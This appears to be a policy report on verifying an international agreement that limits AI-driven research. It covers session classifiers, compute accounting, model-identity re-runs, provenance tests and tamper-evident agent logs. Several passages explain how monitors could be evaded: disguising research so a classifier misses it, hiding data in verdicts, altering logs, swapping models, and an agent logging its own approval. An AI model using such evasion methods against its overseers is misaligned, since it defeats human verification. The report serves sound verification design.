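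AI companies already use such classifiers to detect misuse. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the prohibited uses, but much harder to prove to outsiders that the classifier covers every session. The company must not be able to switch off or alter the classifier, and some sessions could bypass it. Scher also warns that inference needs relatively few chips, so this method would give high confidence only if nearly all the relevant clusters in a country used it.

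A classifier also can't settle questions that the treaty leaves open. In the earlier example of faster inference code, two lawyers could read the whole session and disagree about whether it broke the rules. The classifier would only apply whichever answer its designers had chosen.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a country's declared data centers handle 10 million sessions a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is prohibited, and a classifier detects 95% of prohibited sessions and wrongly flags 1% of permitted ones. Each day it would flag 9,500 prohibited sessions and 99,900 permitted ones. The detection and false-alarm rates are assumptions, since Scher gives no measured ones for this task.

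| | Prohibited | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per day | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Flagged | 9,500 | 99,900 | 109,400 |

Only 9,500 of the 109,400 flags are correct, or about 9%. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 1,100 people eight hours every day, and those people would see a lot of innocent material. The share of correct flags depends heavily on where inspectors look. If 1 in 10 sessions were prohibited in some part of a company's research department, about 91% of the same classifier's flags there would be correct.

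Inspectors can do much better by judging whole projects. Suppose 100,000 projects each run 100 sessions a day, and 100 of those projects run all the prohibited sessions. A permitted project gets one false flag a day on average, while a prohibited one gets about 95 flags. If inspectors investigate only projects with at least 10 flags in a day, they will find essentially all the prohibited projects. If the errors are independent, they will investigate fewer than one permitted project every three months.

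A project could try to stay below the limit by mixing a few prohibited sessions with many ordinary ones. With 5 prohibited sessions out of 100, it would almost never reach 10 flags in a day. But over ten days it would collect about 57 flags, compared with about 10 for an innocent project, so inspectors could easily tell the two apart by counting flags over the longer period.

This calculation's weak point is that it assumes errors are independent. A hospital that trains models to read X-rays might use much of the same code and vocabulary as an AI laboratory, so the classifier could flag nearly all of its sessions. In the worst case, all 99,900 false flags come from 999 innocent projects of this kind. Inspectors would then have to examine 1,099 projects, and again only 9% would be prohibited.

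Grouping sessions into projects would still give inspectors much less to examine, with about 1,100 projects instead of 109,400 sessions. Once they had cleared the hospital, they wouldn't have to clear it again the next day. They could clear projects with registered research plans even faster. The real error rates will probably lie between these extremes, and companies could measure them now by running a trial classifier on their own traffic.

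### Privacy and disguised work

A system that scans everyone's conversations with AI for forbidden research could also be used to find dissidents. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse his mechanisms for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. Companies and armed forces would worry about exposing trade and military secrets. A comment on *Article VII* says that inspectors should get only the information they need for verification, and the article would allow different methods at data centers that are sensitive for national security. That flexibility may be politically necessary, but a state could use it to hide a prohibited project.

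Sending out only verdicts reduces these risks but doesn't remove them. A dishonest designer could make the classifier flag criticism of the government, or use its verdicts to send out secrets. Ten million yes-or-no verdicts a day could encode more than a megabyte of stolen information. Both sides would therefore need to examine the classifier before installing it and limit how many flags could leave the building. They could also classify only agents that run for a long time or can launch experiments, which would miss some research but leave most private users' conversations unclassified.

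Hardware monitoring is less intrusive, but it may still reveal secrets. Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as privacy-preserving because they contain no weights or data, but Tang and colleagues could identify the type of network from similar readings, and a company might regard that as a secret. A sensitive probe on the power cable is more worrying. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical measurements of chips to recover the design and weights of neural networks. A state might reasonably refuse to let its rival attach such a device unless it, too, reported only a verdict.

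Disguise is a serious problem for content classifiers. People already word requests to get past companies' filters, and they could present AI research as something else or split it into pieces that each look harmless. An agent capable of doing the research would probably be good at disguising it too. A fixed classifier is especially vulnerable if a developer can get a copy and practice against it, as Rahman and Tajdari found with hardware readings.

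Inspectors could respond by updating the classifier often and secretly adding prohibited sessions to see how many it catches. Some of those sessions would have to be well disguised. Kimpson found that his corrupted detector still recognized ordinary training but missed disguised training, so testing it only on ordinary training would have given inspectors false confidence.

Verification is also easier because research requires experiments as well as text. Testing a new training method means running it, and that experiment is not inference even if the conversation behind it was about a web shop. If it runs on a declared chip, the hardware sensors have another chance to detect it. A developer could avoid the sensors by running the research conversations on declared chips and the experiments on undeclared ones, but it would then have to obtain and hide the undeclared chips.

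## Accounting for compute and checking declared research budgets

Even if inspectors can't tell what every session is for, they can use compute accounting, which subtracts the uses a facility's owner has declared from the total computing the facility could have done. The owner then has to explain the remainder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version for large training runs. The data center keeps a registry of what its chips do, and inspectors test whether the registry is accurate. The owner then has to show that too few unverified chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) remain for a forbidden run. This is hard to show for a large training run, and harder for restricted research, which needs far fewer chip-hours.

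### The balance

A facility's computing over any period is

number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time.

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilization performs about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. Inspectors can count the chips and the hours. If they distrust the manufacturer's figure for peak speed, they can compare the chip with a known one, or take it apart layer by layer and scan the circuits.

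Utilization is the main difficulty in accounting for compute. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software, and outsiders have no simple way to determine it. They suggest three ways to do the accounting anyway.

Inspectors could assume that the owner ran every declared job about as efficiently as anyone could. Suppose the 100,000 chips run for a day, which is 2.4 million chip-hours, and the declared jobs add up to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilization, those jobs would take the whole day. But if a skilled team could reach 50%, the jobs needed only 1.9 million chip-hours, and the owner could have used the other 480,000 for undeclared work. Cautious inspectors would therefore assume 50%, but an honest owner who managed only 40% then couldn't account for a fifth of the site's chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest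 that inspectors could help such an owner become more efficient, but between rivals that would mean giving away technology.

Inspectors could also estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips use. The number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy depends on the type of calculation, how much data it moves, its clock speed and its cooling. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Chips in training also often repeat calculations to avoid storing the results, so inspectors have to separate repeated work from new work. The method is easier to apply to inference, where chips don't normally repeat calculations in this way.

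A dishonest owner could also exploit differences between machines. Suppose one server's power reading is consistent with either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and a second server's reading is consistent with either 200 of A or 100 of B. The owner declares 100 of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second. The first server actually did 200 of B and the second did 200 of A, so the declaration hides half the work but still matches both power readings. To prevent this, inspectors could require owners to assign each job to the machine that does it best.

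Finally, inspectors could use the classification methods described earlier to count only the chip-hours whose power draw or network traffic matches a declared job. An owner might defeat this method by running a job in fewer chip-hours while imitating its usual pattern. The method works best as a check on the efficiency assumption, because a new technique that raises utilization may also change the pattern.

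### Expected errors, and the nuclear comparison

Nuclear inspectors use a similar balance. At a plant that handles plutonium, they take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with the closing stock. The two rarely match exactly, even when nothing has been diverted, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks in the pipes. Inspectors therefore estimate how much measurement error to expect and investigate any gap too large for it to explain.

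Nuclear material accounting works less well as plants get bigger. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the error is 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the IAEA's working figure of 8 kilograms for the amount needed to make a bomb.

Compute accounting has the same weakness, and inspectors also cannot go back and measure past chip use. Stolen plutonium is physically missing, so inspectors who doubt a balance can measure the stock again, which the IAEA does even though it is slow and expensive. A chip used for a secret experiment is still in its rack afterward, so the meters and logs that record its use have to be in place beforehand.

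The kind of error also matters. If a daily error of 2% is random and independent from day to day, the error in a 100-day average is only about 0.2%. But if inspectors have the wrong figure for utilization, they make the same mistake every day, and observing for longer doesn't reduce the error.

### Reserving shares of a company's compute

The AI Futures Project proposed a rule based on this kind of balance in August 2026. Each company would have to devote at least a fixed share of its compute to external inference and another to published safety research, for example 70% and 25%. That would leave 5% for improving capabilities, including training, experiments and running the AI systems that do the research. IFP favors a looser version in which governments would step in only after automated research crossed a risk threshold, and would then encourage companies to move compute and talent to products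 or safety work.

Minimum shares are easier to verify than a direct cap on research. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can check a required activity just by confirming that it took place, but to check a ban they must account for everything else as well. A company that must prove it used 70,000 chips for customers also has good reason to keep proper records, because it fails if they are poor. Inspectors still need to know how many chips the company has, since 70% of the declared chips may be much less than 70% of the total.

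How much this would change depends on what companies do now, which they rarely disclose. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, including training, and about $2.7 billion on inference for customers, a split of roughly 60% to 40%. The estimate relies on press reports of the company's projections, and the inference figure is derived indirectly from its profit margin. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI estimates about $5 billion in research and development computing, of which the final training runs took only about $500 million.

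The split has probably changed since. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, both for training and for serving customers. In 2025 it spent about 60 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, inference alone would have cost $9.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the whole compute and infrastructure bill, so the ratio must have fallen.

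Anthropic counted about 6% of its research computing as going to safety in one week of July 2026. Given that share and the 2025 split, the proposal would require roughly seven times as much safety computing and would cut capabilities research from about 57% of total computing to 5%.

The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate how the rules would affect progress. It assumed that the rules begin when AI can fully automate software engineering, that companies use their whole 5% for capabilities, and that the published safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5% would. It compared the result with two of its forecasters' median expectations of progress without the rules. The group concluded that the shares would make the period of rapid automated progress last much longer, but that most of the extra time would come at relatively low levels of capability, where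 it considers delay less valuable. It therefore suggests measuring capabilities regularly and adjusting the shares.

A cap on research computing also partly avoids the dispute over whether labor can replace computing. Once AI systems do nearly all the research, the AI researchers and their experiments run on the same 5% of computing, so the cap limits both labor and experiments. In the formula given earlier, cutting both inputs elevenfold makes research eleven times slower, whatever the value of σ. The real slowdown would be somewhat smaller because human researchers don't run on chips.

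A limit set as a percentage of compute would also weaken as companies bought more chips. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. If a company's compute tripled every year, then in a little over two years a 5% share would equal the amount it originally used for capabilities research. A treaty meant to restrict research for longer should state the limit as a number of chips or FLOP.

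### A worked example

At the site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the proposed shares assign 70,000 to serving customers, 25,000 to published safety research and 5,000 to capabilities research. An accounting error of 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, would amount to 2,000 chips, or 40% of the capabilities allowance. That is also 250 times the 8-chip scale at which researchers developed many of the innovations that Barnett catalogued. At 40% utilization, 2,000 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above that level.

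For inspectors to be confident of catching a diversion, it would have to be larger than this suggests. Suppose 2% is the standard error, meaning the typical size of a random miss, and the errors follow a bell curve. To limit false alarms at an honest site to 5% of balances, inspectors must ignore any gap below about 1.65 standard errors. For a 95% chance of detection, a diversion must exceed that threshold by another 1.65 standard errors, for a total of about 3.3 standard errors, or 6.6%.

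| Standard error | In chips | Diversion that inspectors would catch 95% of the time | Compared with the 5,000-chip allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 6,600 chips | 132% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 3,300 chips | 66% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 1,650 chips | 33% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 330 chips | 7% |

If inspectors' measurements had a 2% error, a company could more than double its capabilities research and still have a fair chance of passing. To catch a diversion of 8 chips, inspectors would need an error of about 0.002%, which is unrealistic when Meta's throughput varies by 1–2% over a day. These figures are for one site. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025, and 2% of that is 34,000.

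Negotiators should therefore decide how much research they can tolerate and set the allowance below it by the amount that inspectors might miss. If they can tolerate 5,000 chips and the standard error is 0.5%, the allowance should be about 3,350. With an error of 2%, inspectors might miss more than 5,000 chips, so even an allowance of zero would be too high.

They can also reduce the quantity that needs measuring. If the company had to put its 5,000 research chips in a separate hall with their own meters, a 2% error there would be only 100 chips. The customers' chips would still need watching, but Baker and colleagues note that inspectors don't have to verify every customer job if those chips are in groups that are impractical for training. Inspectors would then depend on the bandwidth limits and memory checks described earlier, with their weaknesses. Safety research would remain a problem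 because it needs chips that can train.

A research budget of zero is the easiest to check. The AI Futures Project suggests a temporary pause in which companies use their compute only for external inference and leave the rest idle. Any training would then be a violation, and low power use would help confirm that chips were idle. The group thinks even this might be hard to verify quickly between states that had made no technical preparations, and that each country might have to switch off most of its chips for a time.

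The size of the real error would have to be measured. IFP recommends that industry and government build a fully verifiable data center, which would be a good place to do this. Engineers could run hidden jobs of known size there and count how many the accountants noticed.

### Checking each line of the budget

Electricity meters on the unit that supplies each server can show which chips were active and for how long. Inspectors would need cameras and tamper-evident seals to protect the meters, and would have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. They could also compare the readings with the heat leaving the building. A single meter for the whole site is cheaper, but inspectors would have to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment, which adds error.

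The main record for the research lines of a declared budget is the log of the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips and records who requested it. The company controls the scheduler and can label a job however it likes, so inspectors would compare the log with the meters and re-run a sample of jobs. Scher and Thiergart warn that re-running requires a computing facility both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". Inspectors could also match each safety research entry to something the company published.

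Customer use leaves better records, but they measure output rather than chip-hours. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token (a small unit of text) needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to process one. At 10% utilization, 70,000 chips could process about 3 trillion tokens a day. If the company has secretly reached 20% utilization, it needs only 35,000 chips for the same work and can use the other 35,000 for research, even though all its token records and invoices are genuine.

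Inspectors could find this out by running the same model on similar chips, though they would have to repeat the test whenever the company improved its software. A company can also have low utilization for legitimate reasons, because companies often sacrifice efficiency to give customers faster replies.

Billing records help confirm that the customers exist. Inspectors could compare token counts with payments, and check the identities of a sample of customers to make sure none is a front for the company's own researchers. The comparison with payments works better for customers who pay by the token than for those on a fixed monthly subscription.

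Checking the sessions themselves requires somebody to keep records of them, and some customers choose services that retain nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest that large customers could keep their own logs, and that companies could delete most data within days or store only a random sample. They estimate that storage would add about 0.01% to the cost of inference. Small customers might be exempt, but a company could also free up chips by serving them a somewhat smaller model than it claims, which they may not notice.

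Many developers also rent chips. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX rents out part of its capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. Inspectors would therefore have to draw up one balance for each site and another for each company. This gives them an extra check, because every rented chip-hour should appear in both the owner's and the renter's records.

The AI Futures Project thinks auditors with the same access as a privileged employee could check all this within American companies. It thinks whistleblower protections and interviews might suffice if penalties were harsh enough. It expects an agreement between states to require hardware such as network taps.

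When a balance doesn't add up, the evidence will usually be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues would first ask for clarification, then focus inspections on the suspicious part of the site, and in extreme cases demand that the owner switch chips off during the investigation. They also consider partial penalties for ambiguous findings. Otherwise, a company could keep each violation small enough to pass as an error.

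### Research through customers

A company can satisfy the 70% rule and still use the inference it sells to customers to improve its models. Suppose it sells inference to an outside firm at the normal price. The firm has the model attempt a million programming problems, discards the failures and sells the successful solutions back as training data. The company accurately records the inference as external, and it needs its own research chips only for training.

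This could be a large loophole. In the example, 70,000 chips serve customers, while the company may use only 5,000 for capabilities research. If the chips serving customers generate the attempts for reinforcement learning, those 5,000 could be enough to update the weights. The company may not even need an outside firm, because ordinary customers also give the model difficult tasks, and their reactions show whether it succeeded.

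The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on customer data or anything else they keep from external inference. Auditors would check both commitments. The ban on training on customer data is easier to enforce because auditors inside the company can see where the logs are stored and who opens them.

The ban on buying data has more gaps. A supplier could describe AI-generated solutions as the work of human programmers, or provide them free in exchange for cheaper inference. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to show where a random sample of their training data came from, by pointing to a public dataset, naming the supplier or producing the program that generated it. But a supplier can lie too. Companies could also store data during a pause and train on it afterwards.

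The proposed rules also would not stop a company from experimenting on its customers without training on their data. For example, it could serve two versions of a model to different users and see which one they prefer. Drafters could allow such tests but count the compute they use toward the research share.

Sales of inference between developers need a similar rule. If two companies ran their research agents on each other's models, each could report the other's research as external inference. The treaty could count that inference toward the buyer's research allowance if inspectors can see both companies' accounts.

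## Confirming which model is running and where it came from

A company that secretly serves its customers a smaller model than it declares can free up chips for research. A laboratory can also run a forbidden model under a permitted model's name. To catch either, inspectors have to confirm which model produced an output, but developers won't give them the weights. Some rules also depend on a model's history, such as when its training ended or what data it was trained on, and this history is harder to establish.

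### Committing to a model and re-running its outputs

Inspectors could check a model's identity in four steps.

1. The developer computes a hash of the weights, the same kind of fingerprint that Shavit's training records use, and gives it to the inspectors. They can't work out the weights from the hash, and the developer can't later produce different weights that match it. This is a cryptographic commitment. It should cover everything that affects the output, so the one in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) also includes number formats, hidden instructions and the rule for choosing words.
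2. While the model runs, the developer stores every prompt and output and sends the inspectors a hash of each record. A device on the cluster's network connections could confirm that no other traffic went in or out, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a design for one.
3. Once the inspectors have the hashes, they choose records at random. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer who knew the choices while the model was still running could change what it did in response.
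4. The developer loads the weights and the chosen records onto a small cluster that both sides guard. The cluster checks them against the hashes, re-runs the model and reports only whether the outputs match.

Checking an output takes less time than producing it, because a model generates tokens one at a time but can process a finished text all at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on strangers' computers, reports that those computers' outputs could be checked up to 100 times faster than they were produced.

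The shared cluster is probably the hardest part to arrange, but small pilots have begun. Amodo, a hardware design firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a system to re-run outputs from a rack of H200 chips. It also says that the startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification methods and publishes the results. The post gives no results from either project.

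Inspectors could avoid the shared cluster by sending questions to the model through its public service and comparing the answers with those of a trusted copy. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), such a test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of alterations, using about ten answers per question. But inspectors would still need a copy they trusted, and a model used only inside a laboratory has no public service. A dishonest developer might also recognize the test questions and use the declared model only for those.

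### Why identical models give different results

Two runs of the same model on the same prompt often produce different text, even when no one is cheating. Chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the answer back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that chips use different orders depending on how many requests they are processing together. The order can also differ between types of chip. The resulting differences in rounding are tiny, but when two words are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered the same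 prompt 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

Their own method sets a tolerance for these differences. To choose the next token, a language model gives every candidate a score, and the software adds random noise and picks the highest total. Anyone who knows the seed, the number that starts the random generator, can reproduce the noise. Inspectors feed the developer's text into the declared model, add the same noise, and calculate for each token

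gap = (score + noise of the token the re-run prefers) − (score + noise of the token the developer reported).

The gap is zero when the tokens are the same, as they were for over 98% of tokens in honest runs. Rounding causes small gaps, because it changes the choice only when two tokens are nearly tied. A different model causes larger and more frequent gaps. To set the tolerance, inspectors run the declared model on several kinds of trusted hardware and see how large the average gap gets. They then flag any batch of text whose average is clearly higher.

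Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with up to 30 billion weights, limiting false alarms to 1%. From about 300 tokens, they could almost perfectly detect a copy whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits. Detecting subtler compression took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because an altered model still picks the same token as the original more than 95% of the time. When the honest runs came from a mix of chips, the largest model's results varied so much that the standard version of the test missed the smallest alterations.

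Inspectors can reach a verdict from much less text if the developer also records some of the model's internal values. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) recorded the 128 largest values in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. Each record takes up 258 bytes. In honest re-runs, including some on different hardware or with different software, at most 28 of the 128 values failed to match. When the developer had secretly added instructions to the prompt, at least 67 failed, and when it had used another model, at least 125 did. With the limit set at 38 mismatches, the test made no errors. But Ong and colleagues expect a slightly retrained model to be much harder to detect.

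Their method also has a weakness that matters greatly for a research ban. A laboratory could generate text with a forbidden model and then run that text through the permitted model, which takes little compute and produces a valid set of internal values. Comparing tokens prevents this, because the permitted model, given the same seed, would have generated different words.

### How many outputs to check

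If a fraction f of outputs is false and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^n. For a 95% chance, n has to be roughly 3/f.

| Share of outputs that are false | Chance of catching one in 100 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 29,956 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of outputs, so the method suits very large services. The site in the earlier example produced about 3 trillion tokens a day for customers. If 0.01% of them came from a forbidden model, that model would produce 300 million tokens a day, enough for a good deal of research. To have a 95% chance of catching it, inspectors would have to check about 30,000 outputs, or 15 million tokens at 500 tokens each. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that generating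 text costs a few dollars per million tokens, so the computation would probably cost less than $100 a day, although the guarded cluster would cost far more.

False alarms are a bigger problem than cost. The formula assumes that the test is always right. If the test wrongly rejects 1% of honest outputs, those 30,000 checks would produce about 300 false alarms and 3 correct detections. Inspectors could reduce false alarms by judging many outputs from the same account together, but a developer could spread its forbidden work over many accounts.

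A better solution is to remove the differences between honest runs, so that any mismatch is suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest recording which requests the chips processed together, or using whole-number arithmetic, where the order of additions doesn't affect the result. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that ordinary inference software is already exactly reproducible if inspectors know the hardware, software and settings, and reports correctly predicting the exact outputs of four Nvidia chip models. Requiring an exact match would also stop a developer from hiding messages in the small variations that a tolerance allows. But the developer would have to disclose a lot about its systems and keep that information up to date, and some companies regard their inference software as a trade secret.

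### Proofs that need no shared hardware

With a zero-knowledge proof, inspectors wouldn't need the shared cluster. The developer commits to the weights and then provides a mathematical proof that the committed model produced a given output. Inspectors can check the proof on their own computers without learning anything about the weights.

These proofs are slow to make. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 986 seconds to prepare its commitments and 803 seconds to prove a single step of a model with 13 billion weights. If every token needed both, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 41 days. Ong and colleagues seem to be mistaken in describing the 803 seconds as the time needed to check a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that for a model about half the size, zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof and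 2.4 seconds to check it.

Newer systems handle a whole text at once. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which was designed for proofs of training, reports taking 131 seconds to prove the operations it covers when a model with 13 billion weights processes 512 tokens. At that speed, the 299 proofs needed to detect a 1% share of false outputs would take about 11 hours. That would be acceptable for occasional audits, but the most capable models are probably many times larger.

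Other researchers save time by proving only part of the computation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the developer commits to the results of every layer of the model and then proves a random selection of layers, which works for models with up to 70 billion weights. However, the proof applies to a copy of the model converted to simpler arithmetic. The copy is not guaranteed to behave like the original, and one early copy wrote nonsense. The lighter protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a run, but each proof includes some of the model's weights, which a developer would not want to send to a rival state.

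Re-running a sample on shared hardware is therefore the better choice for now, if the two sides can agree on the hardware. If they can't, slow proofs of a few hundred outputs would be much better than nothing.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

A matching hash shows that the model running today is the one the developer committed to, but not how the developer made it. Hashes also can't show whether two models are related, because similar models don't have similar hashes.

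If both models are on the shared cluster, inspectors can compare their weights directly. Models trained separately from random starting points have very different weights, whereas a lightly retrained copy has weights close to its parent's. Without the weights, inspectors can compare the models' behavior. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that gives many random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated models. If the unrelated models match the parent's next token on at most 40% of prompts and the suspect matches it on 70%, the suspect is probably a descendant, provided there are enough prompts that the difference is too large to be a coincidence.

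Such a test is useful when a developer denies having copied a forbidden model, but much less useful under the nine-month rule, where a developer may want to prove that its model descends from an older one. If a company kept training an old model without changing its official date, the test would correctly show that the result descends from the old model, but inspectors would need the training records to find out how much had changed.

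Developers can alter a model in three common ways without losing much of its ability, and each causes different problems for inspectors.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data. It changes the model's hash, but the model usually stays close enough to its parent for a lineage test to link the two. Inspectors would still have to find out what the model had learned, since the new data might be cooking recipes or research on training methods.

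Merging combines the weights of two or more related models, often by averaging them. It needs no training and very little computation, so sensors designed to detect training would miss it. The merged model can have some of each parent's skills. It would count as a new model under a permitted-models list, but a rule based on age would have to specify which parent's date applies. The most recent date is safer, because otherwise a developer could merge a new model into an old one and keep the old date.

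Distillation trains one model, the student, on text written by another model, the teacher. The student may share no weights with the teacher, in which case comparing their weights reveals no relationship. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that distillation is difficult to detect from the student alone, but easier when investigators also have an earlier version of the student. A treaty could require developers to keep earlier versions of their models for this purpose. The method focuses on a simple case, with one teacher and distillation as the last stage of training, but developers may use several teachers.

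A watermark, a faint statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, can also reveal distillation. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a student trained on 40,000 passages from a watermarked teacher. Tests detected the watermark in about 80% of the student's texts, compared with less than 1.5% of texts from students of an unmarked teacher. The student's accuracy was only about 3% below the teacher's, although the student was already a capable model before distillation. Watermarks could help a state show that a foreign laboratory had copied its models. They would not stop a laboratory from distilling its own model, because the laboratory could use an unmarked copy.

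### Proving what data a model learned from

The most reliable evidence of a model's origin would be a complete record of its training that ends with the hash of the model now in use. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how to test whether such a record is genuine. Inspectors re-run parts of the training, as in Shavit's scheme, and make two further checks.

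The developer has to commit in advance to a random seed, which fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the data. This makes it much harder to choose starting weights or a data order that leads to final weights the developer made some other way. The second check relies on models temporarily memorizing what they have just seen. An intermediate version of the model should do unusually well on the data listed immediately before it in the training record, and if it doesn't, the developer probably used different data. Together, the procedures caught every attack known at the time from earlier research on forged training records.

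Baker and colleagues point out that these methods have had limited testing and that nobody has shown they would stop new attacks. They add that a developer could submit training code that copies finished weights out of the supposed data instead of learning from it, and that a fixed random order is impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in much reinforcement learning. Scher also thinks the methods need more research before inspectors can use them.

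Progress since 2023 has mostly been on secrecy and exact re-runs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show which batches of declared data went into fine-tuning. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) re-runs blocks of the fine-tuning in a protected part of the developer's hardware, so the weights never leave the company. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that software developers have extended a method for exactly repeatable inference to make reinforcement learning fully reproducible. Inspectors could re-run such training exactly, but they still couldn't fix the order of the data in advance.

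Verifying a treaty requires proof that a developer used only the declared data, and some newer methods don't provide it. *ZKPROV* (2025) saves computation by offering statistical evidence that a model learned from an approved dataset, rather than proving the whole training process. That could reassure a hospital that wants a model trained on real medical records. But a model trained on every approved document could also have been trained on a forbidden one, so inspectors would still need a record of the entire training run.

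### What a permitted model can still do

A model can get better at research without any change to its weights. Its developer can write better instructions, connect it to tools that launch experiments, or have it attempt a problem a thousand times and keep the solution that scores best. The weights' hash would stay the same and every re-run would still match, so an identity check would not detect the improvement.

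Inspectors could require the developer to commit to its standing instructions and tools as well. Re-running an output requires the full prompt anyway, and Ong and colleagues detected hidden additions as short as four tokens. But developers constantly improve instructions and tools for ordinary products, so a treaty that froze them would affect far more than research. If the treaty let developers change them freely, the body that approved a model would have little idea what that model could do a year later.

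Identity checks also don't show what a model is being used for. The two agents in the earlier example, one writing a training script and the other working on an online shop, would both pass. Still, the checks could make content classifiers more reliable. If the shared cluster ran the classifier on the same records it used for the re-runs, a developer couldn't substitute a harmless conversation for the real one.

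## Records of AI agents' activity that cannot be altered unnoticed

Re-running outputs and classifying conversations both depend on records that the developer keeps. Research agents also change code, start experiments and pass work to each other, so their records have to cover these actions as well as text. Inspectors who want to know whether a person approved a training run need such a record, and some assurance that nobody altered it before the inspection.

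### What a useful record contains

Suppose an agent tests a new training method on eight chips. A useful record would include:

- the hash of the model's weights and the version of the software that runs the agent
- the agent's standing instructions and its current task
- every tool call (a request to use something outside the model, such as a code editor), with its details and result
- the exact changes to the code
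- the job that the agent started, with its data, settings, chips and running time
- the person who approved the job, and exactly what that person approved

Log entries need detail because an entry such as "started a training job" could describe almost any training job. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) finds this weakness in a draft internet standard for agents. The standard's minimum log would name the action an agent requested but could omit details that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient of an email.

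Agents often record the approvals they receive, so these records need particular care. In Zhao's main example, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of one. Zhao counts this as a violation of the firm's policy, which requires a permission that names the recipient and the attachment.

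A treaty that required human approval of training runs could use the same test. A separate system would record each approval before the run, together with the hash of the code, the data and the maximum number of chips. Inspectors could then compare the approval with the actual job.

### How a tamper-evident log works

In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains the hash of the one before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a typical design, in which the software computes an entry's hash from its number, its content and the previous entry's hash. The table shows a log with three entries, using invented hashes that are much shorter than real ones.

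| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 12 proposes a new training method | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent 12 starts a training job on 8 chips | 7c1e | b93a |
| 3 | Agent 12 saves the trained model | b93a | 40d7 |

As soon as the software writes entry 3, the developer sends its hash, 40d7, to the inspectors. They learn nothing about the content.

A month later, the developer changes entry 2 to "Agent 12 updates a spam filter". The new content has a different hash, say e158, but entry 3 still contains b93a. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch. The developer could fix it by putting e158 into entry 3, but this would change entry 3's hash to, say, 9f02. The log would then look consistent, and only the inspectors' copy of 40d7 would reveal the change. Deleting entry 3 from the original log wouldn't work either, because the last hash would then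 be b93a instead of 40d7.

The protection therefore depends on someone else holding the latest hash, and starts only when they receive it. If the developer sent one hash a day, it would have up to a day to remove a short experiment from the log. A typical hash is 32 bytes, so sending one every minute would use only about 46 kilobytes a day.

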